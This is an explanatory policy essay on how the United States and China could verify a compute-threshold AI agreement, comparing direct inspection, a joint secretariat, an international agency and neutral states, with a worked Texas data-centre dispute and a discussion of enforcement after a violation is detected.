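Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking advanced AI chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record new ones as they leave the factory and later check where a random sample has gone. This would work less well for chips already in use when tracking began. Inspectors would have to find those through sales records, voluntary declarations and intelligence, and some owners would have good reason to hide them.

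Chips that work only with a regularly renewed licence could make hidden data centres less useful. But whoever issues the licences could shut down the other side's computing during a dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also describe a version in which the inspected party issues its own licences and the verifier only watches. This version protects the inspected party from a hostile rival, but the verifier can no longer stop a violation it sees.

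Devices also cannot show whether governments have chosen the right rule. Better algorithms, for example, would gradually undermine the declared-run agreement's threshold. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a laboratory could match a model trained at the threshold with an eighth of the compute. The laboratory would not have to declare the run, and the equipment would correctly show that it had complied with the agreement.

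Lowering the threshold would bring that run back under the agreement, but it would also cover many smaller laboratories and harmless projects. A rule based on what a model can do would be closer to governments' concerns, but MIRI warns that AI abilities are advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. The parties would have to revise the rules regularly, and each would probably favour changes that fell more heavily on the other. If the verification devices could check only the original rule, the side that benefited from it would have another reason to oppose a new one.

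## Proposed institutions for verifying an AI agreement

Somebody has to decide when such rules need revising, who reads the meters and how to respond to an unusual reading. Under the four main proposals, the rival governments could inspect each other directly, run a technical secretariat together, give the work to a standing international agency, or bring in states outside the race. Nobody is negotiating such an agreement yet, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the present US-Chinese dialogue as an arms control negotiation.

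The entries below describe roughly how the four institutions would work under the declared-run agreement. Where the published proposals leave a question open, the entry gives the most likely arrangement.

| | Rival parties | Joint secretariat | International agency | Outside states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects data | Each side's inspectors and intelligence services | Joint staff, from national records | The agency's inspectors and sensors, with tips from members | The host of a shared facility, or invited inspectors |
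| Who interprets it | Each government | Joint staff, then both governments | Agency staff | Outside experts |
| Who can trigger a challenge inspection | Either side, within a quota | The staff, or both governments together | Any member, or an automatic alarm | Whoever the parties authorise |
| Who declares a breach | Each government for itself | Both governments together | A board of member states | The parties, or an outside state with a casting vote |
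| Who appoints and pays | Each government | Both governments | The members | The parties choose the states and share the cost |
| What an interested member could do | Refuse entry, or invent a suspicion to see a site | Block any finding against itself | Lobby the board, withhold money or plant false tips | Put pressure on the outside state |

### Rivals inspecting each other

Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which a state or an international body examines another state's conduct, from indirect verification, in which it relies on an intermediary, usually a domestic regulator. Under indirect verification, an international organisation might check only that China had written the agreement's rules into its own law, much as happens in civil aviation. They expect verifiers to prefer direct verification because it gives them more reliable information, and inspected parties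 to prefer indirect verification because it keeps their most valuable secrets inside the country. Harack and colleagues take no position on which method an AI agreement should use.

A domestic regulator also has a stake, since it would have to report its country's leading laboratory to a rival. Neither the United States nor China has an obvious candidate for the job. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names about nine bodies on each side with some part in AI policy, but finds no US body clearly responsible for evaluating models and no Chinese body with clear authority to judge the risks of the most advanced ones.

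*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI, makes the most detailed case for direct inspection. It contains a full draft treaty, much stricter than the declared-run agreement. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for any above 10²². A run of 10²² operations would take 16 Nvidia H100 chips about a week. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Scher and colleagues believe that neither country would accept anyone else's analysis, so each would also maintain its own verification effort, built on its intelligence services.

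That belief is plausible, and it is the best argument for direct inspection. But either country's inspectors could withhold approval, and the article on training does not require them to give a reason. A rival could therefore delay hundreds of harmless runs without inventing a violation. Inspectors under the declared-run agreement would have less power to obstruct, because they would check declarations and could not refuse a run.

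### A secretariat that both governments control

If the records of chip use looked wrong, the staff of Daley's joint secretariat would ask for managed access, a visit in which the host can restrict what inspectors see beyond the point in question. Daley wants a rapid challenge process. He does not say who would appoint or pay the secretariat's staff, but he points out that no cryptographic protocol can settle who should judge ambiguous evidence.

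Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with a technical body under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council would appoint the body's director-general for four years, with the power to recall them at any time, and set a budget that its members pay. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto what the technical body does.

Challenge inspections also need consensus. If China suspected an American site, the inspection could go ahead only if the United States agreed. Once it agreed, the United States would have 24 hours to open the site to a team that both sides had approved. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

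Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the opposite default. A member can demand an inspection of another member, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the inspected member cannot refuse. Scher and colleagues' procedure does not limit how often a superpower can veto inspections of itself. If an AI treaty copied the convention's default, a dishonest accuser could still demand pointless visits, but a quota of 20 would limit their number.

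The two designs also protect secrets differently. Daley wants the inspected party to be able to check what the secretariat collects and passes on. In the MIRI draft, challenge inspectors are supposed to report only what is relevant to the treaty, but the technical body must give the US and Chinese governments everything it receives, unfiltered. A laboratory worried about espionage would therefore gain little from dealing with the technical body instead of the rival government.

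Consensus also makes the rules hard to update. Wasil and colleagues cite the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which countries coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology. Other members have accused Russia of single-handedly blocking updates to its control lists. The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem by letting its director-general change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would last 30 days unless the council approved it for longer. That would help with a sudden advance in algorithms, but either superpower could restore the old threshold after 30 days by withholding its consent.

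### A standing international agency

The IAEA is the usual model for an international agency. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what each of its methods could offer AI. The agency's politics may be as instructive as its tools. According to Wasil and colleagues' case studies, 13 of the 35 seats on its board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects countries to the other 22 for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. Appointing the director general requires two thirds of the board and the approval of the full membership. An AI agency built this way would give the United States and China permanent seats, but neither could appoint its head or block a finding alone.

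In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) propose creating a new agency rather than expanding the IAEA's role. They would borrow from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has experience working with private industry, and from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs a worldwide network of 337 monitoring facilities. The new agency would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, and send inspectors when it noticed something unusual.

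Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an unusual reading automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because states have tended not to demand one when the violator has a powerful patron. With an automatic trigger, a small country would not have to accuse a large one. A hostile government would also lose some influence, since its accusations would no longer be the only way to start an inspection.

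Members would have to agree in advance on how sensitive such a trigger should be, as with the tolerance for re-run training steps. If the agency checked 1,000 data centres every month and 1% of the checks on innocent sites raised an alarm, it would have about 120 false alarms a year to investigate.

Staffing an AI agency may be harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons organisation also loses experienced people because it limits their service to seven years. An AI agency could borrow engineers from companies or governments, but they would bring their employers' interests with them. Most chemical inspection procedures from 1997 still worked in 2026, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change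 enough every six to 24 months that inspectors would have to keep revising theirs.

An agency can still follow up tips from hostile sources, as the IAEA did with Israel's copies of the Iranian archive. It also did so after the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group that wanted to overthrow the Iranian government, exposed secret nuclear work in Iran in 2002. IAEA inspectors then found for themselves that Iran had violated its obligations.

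Harack and colleagues think institutions are especially useful when three or more states must cooperate in complicated ways. On that reasoning, the United States and China could begin without an agency. Their need for one would grow as other countries acquired large clusters of chips or rented them to American and Chinese laboratories.

### How neutral are the outsiders?

States outside the AI race could host equipment, send inspectors or act as tie-breakers. A host could provide the neutral data centre where the two sides test each other's encrypted records. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that a host could seize the building by force, and suggest that the parties might reserve the right to wipe the computers inside. They don't expect hosting to bring much diplomatic power, particularly if several countries have such centres and none can threaten to shut down the whole system.

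They also describe a more ambitious use for these centres. The United States and China could gradually move some of their own AI computing into neutral countries, matching each other step by step. A government that left the agreement would then risk losing those chips. However, the host country would have much more to gain from seizing the chips, and might be tempted to do so if it needed computing power.

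Harack and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering whose members send experts to assess each other, as a precedent for inspections by outsiders. Breaking ties is a more demanding role than inspecting. The MIRI draft lets the Executive Council invite other countries to its debates and share sensitive information with them, but they would not have a vote. Full membership wouldn't let them break ties either, because each new member of a body that works by consensus adds another veto.

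Few outside parties capable of verifying an agreement are independent of both the United States and China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that relying on AI from American or Chinese companies would expose middle powers' economies, politics and security to decisions made elsewhere. It also advises them against trying to become self-sufficient or cutting off useful partnerships, so some dependence will remain. A government that runs its public services on an American model, buys American chips and relies on American troops would find it hard to rule against the United States, and one whose data centres run on Chinese equipment would have the same difficulty with China.

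Taiwan is the extreme case of a party with its own stakes. It makes most of the world's AI chips, so any scheme for tracking them needs its help. Scher and colleagues suggest including it through an arrangement like its existing one with the United States and the IAEA, which allows nuclear inspections even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But China claims Taiwan and the United States arms it, so Taiwan could hardly judge a dispute between them.

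A country that depends on both sides is not necessarily neutral. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would be 5 units worse off if it ruled against the United States, because it would lose trade and protection, and 2 units worse off if it cleared the United States, because China would be angry. If the country finds that the United States cheated, it will say so only if a false ruling would leave it more than 3 units worse off in other ways, such as through lost reputation or a more dangerous world. Like the friendly verifier in the earlier example, the country would be convincing when it accused the United States and less convincing when it cleared the United States. A panel of several countries voting in secret would be harder to punish, although a unanimous result would reveal how everyone voted.

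### An undeclared run in Texas

A dispute between the two governments shows how much the choice of institution matters. Suppose the declared-run agreement sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A data centre in Texas with the equivalent of 40,000 H100 chips has declared no large run, but power readings show it operating near full load for ten weeks. Network data show heavy traffic between groups of chips, which is typical of training. China says the United States has hidden a training run. The United States replies that the site was doing permitted military work and that it cannot discuss the details.

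No shared rule on military AI defines what is "permitted". Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that both countries stayed out of a declaration in February that about a third of the countries at the summit accepted. But the declared-run agreement covers training for any purpose, so a large military training run would still breach it. Washington's defence works only if the chips were doing something other than training, such as running finished models to analyse intelligence or simulating weapons. Some simulations, like training, produce heavy traffic between chips.

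The power readings can't show whether the training exceeded the threshold. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the site could have performed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ in ten weeks. If training used 30% to 50% of that capacity, it took 0.7 to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, a range that includes the threshold. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, caution that rough energy measurements may reveal only large violations. They also think that even a visit to a data centre could probably detect unauthorised training only if its chips kept logs of their activity.

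**Direct inspection.** China might demand to visit a US facility, and the United States might offer access only to the meter room, because inspectors who went further could learn how its intelligence services use AI. China could not tell whether the United States was hiding a breach or protecting a secret, and China might have raised its concern partly to see inside the facility. It could respond within days by withholding its own declarations, but other governments would have little reason to believe either side.

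**Joint secretariat.** American and Chinese engineers already have the same meter readings. They can agree on the site's maximum output and record that they disagree about how much of it was used for training. Under the MIRI voting rules, the United States can then veto both the inspection and any finding of a breach. Daley's staff could request managed access themselves, but he does not say what happens if the host refuses. Even without an inspection, the joint staff would have narrowed the dispute to a question that could be settled from logs.

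**International agency.** The readings trigger an alarm, so no government has to make an accusation. If the United States turns inspectors away, the agency's board can vote to find it in breach. US allies on the board will be under pressure to vote no, and China may press some other members to vote yes. An agency modeled on the IAEA cannot punish anyone itself, so it would refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States could veto any action. China could do the same if the site were in China.

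**Outside states.** The United States sends encrypted logs to a neutral data centre, where software reports only whether any training run exceeded the threshold. Because China has helped examine the building and the software, it does not have to rely much on the host's honesty. A dependent country is therefore more acceptable as a host than as a tie-breaker, because a tie-breaker can offer only its judgement. The test works only if the Texas site produced cryptographic commitments during those ten weeks. If the agreement exempted military computers from making them, the outside state would have nothing reliable to test.

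Negotiators would therefore have to decide how to treat military computers before any dispute arose. They could require the same commitments from every large site and restrict the test to the size of the run. Or they could exempt military sites but limit the connections between their chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. With neither safeguard, either government could easily use "permitted military work" as an excuse under all four institutions.

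### After detection

Even if logs showed that a state had violated an AI agreement, the other parties would still have to decide how to respond. In 1961 Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked what happens after a verifier detects a violation. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts Iklé's argument that inspection cannot deter a state that expects to discourage, avoid or absorb the response.

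Iklé distinguished restorative measures, which return the military balance to what it was before the agreement, from punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off. Restorative measures deter little, because a violator loses nothing by trying. If inspectors catch 90% of secret runs and the other side merely cancels out the advantage each time, the violator still gains from one attempt in ten. If a penalty always followed detection, just over a ninth of the gain would be enough to deter cheating. If other governments respond to only one detection in five and the violator otherwise keeps its gain, the penalty must be more than four and a half times the gain.

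For AI, even restoring the balance may be impossible, because the violator can keep copies of the finished model. China could train a similar one, but it would start months behind. Daley suggests a graduated response, such as stricter inspections or suspending access to each other's markets. Suspending trade would also hurt the country that did it. This resembles the "double sacrifice" Iklé thought necessary, in which a government would spend more on defence and accept the risk of a faster arms race.

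The states most willing to make such sacrifices are usually those with the most at stake. Roberts found that arms control among many countries depended on a few especially interested states. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. A country without advanced AI laboratories might show as little interest in a dispute over a data centre in Texas.

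Neutral verifiers and interested governments have different parts to play. Iklé wanted the evidence to seem "authoritative and impartial" to the public, but Roberts observes that many friends of the United States had come to find American evidence unreliable. An international agency or a neutral data centre could provide proof that other countries would not accept from Washington or Beijing. Roberts also suspects that some governments disputed the evidence because that was easier than joining in penalties. Better proof would remove that excuse, but it would not make those governments more willing to take part.

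The MIRI draft goes furthest on enforcement. Its Executive Council could call for sanctions or require a violator to give up chips. Any member could also take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. These would be a last resort, and the country taking them would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. Scher and colleagues argue that states would defend themselves anyway against a threat they thought could kill everyone, and that explicit rules make deterrence clearer and abuse less likely.

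But a country would need only "credible evidence" to act, without waiting for a finding from the council. The council would review the action afterwards, and if the review required consensus, an attacker with a seat could block any criticism. The United States could therefore veto an inspection of its own site in Texas, yet bomb a Chinese site based on its own intelligence. The threat of an attack may not be believable between two nuclear powers. It would be more believable against weaker states, which have no seat on the council.

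A smaller response that the parties had agreed on in advance might be more useful. They could decide, for example, that if a suspicious site stays closed to inspectors for ten days, the other side may close one of its own sites of similar size. China could use this right without proving that the United States had cheated or persuading anyone else to act. The measure would still be only restorative, so a government that badly wanted to hide a training run might accept it.
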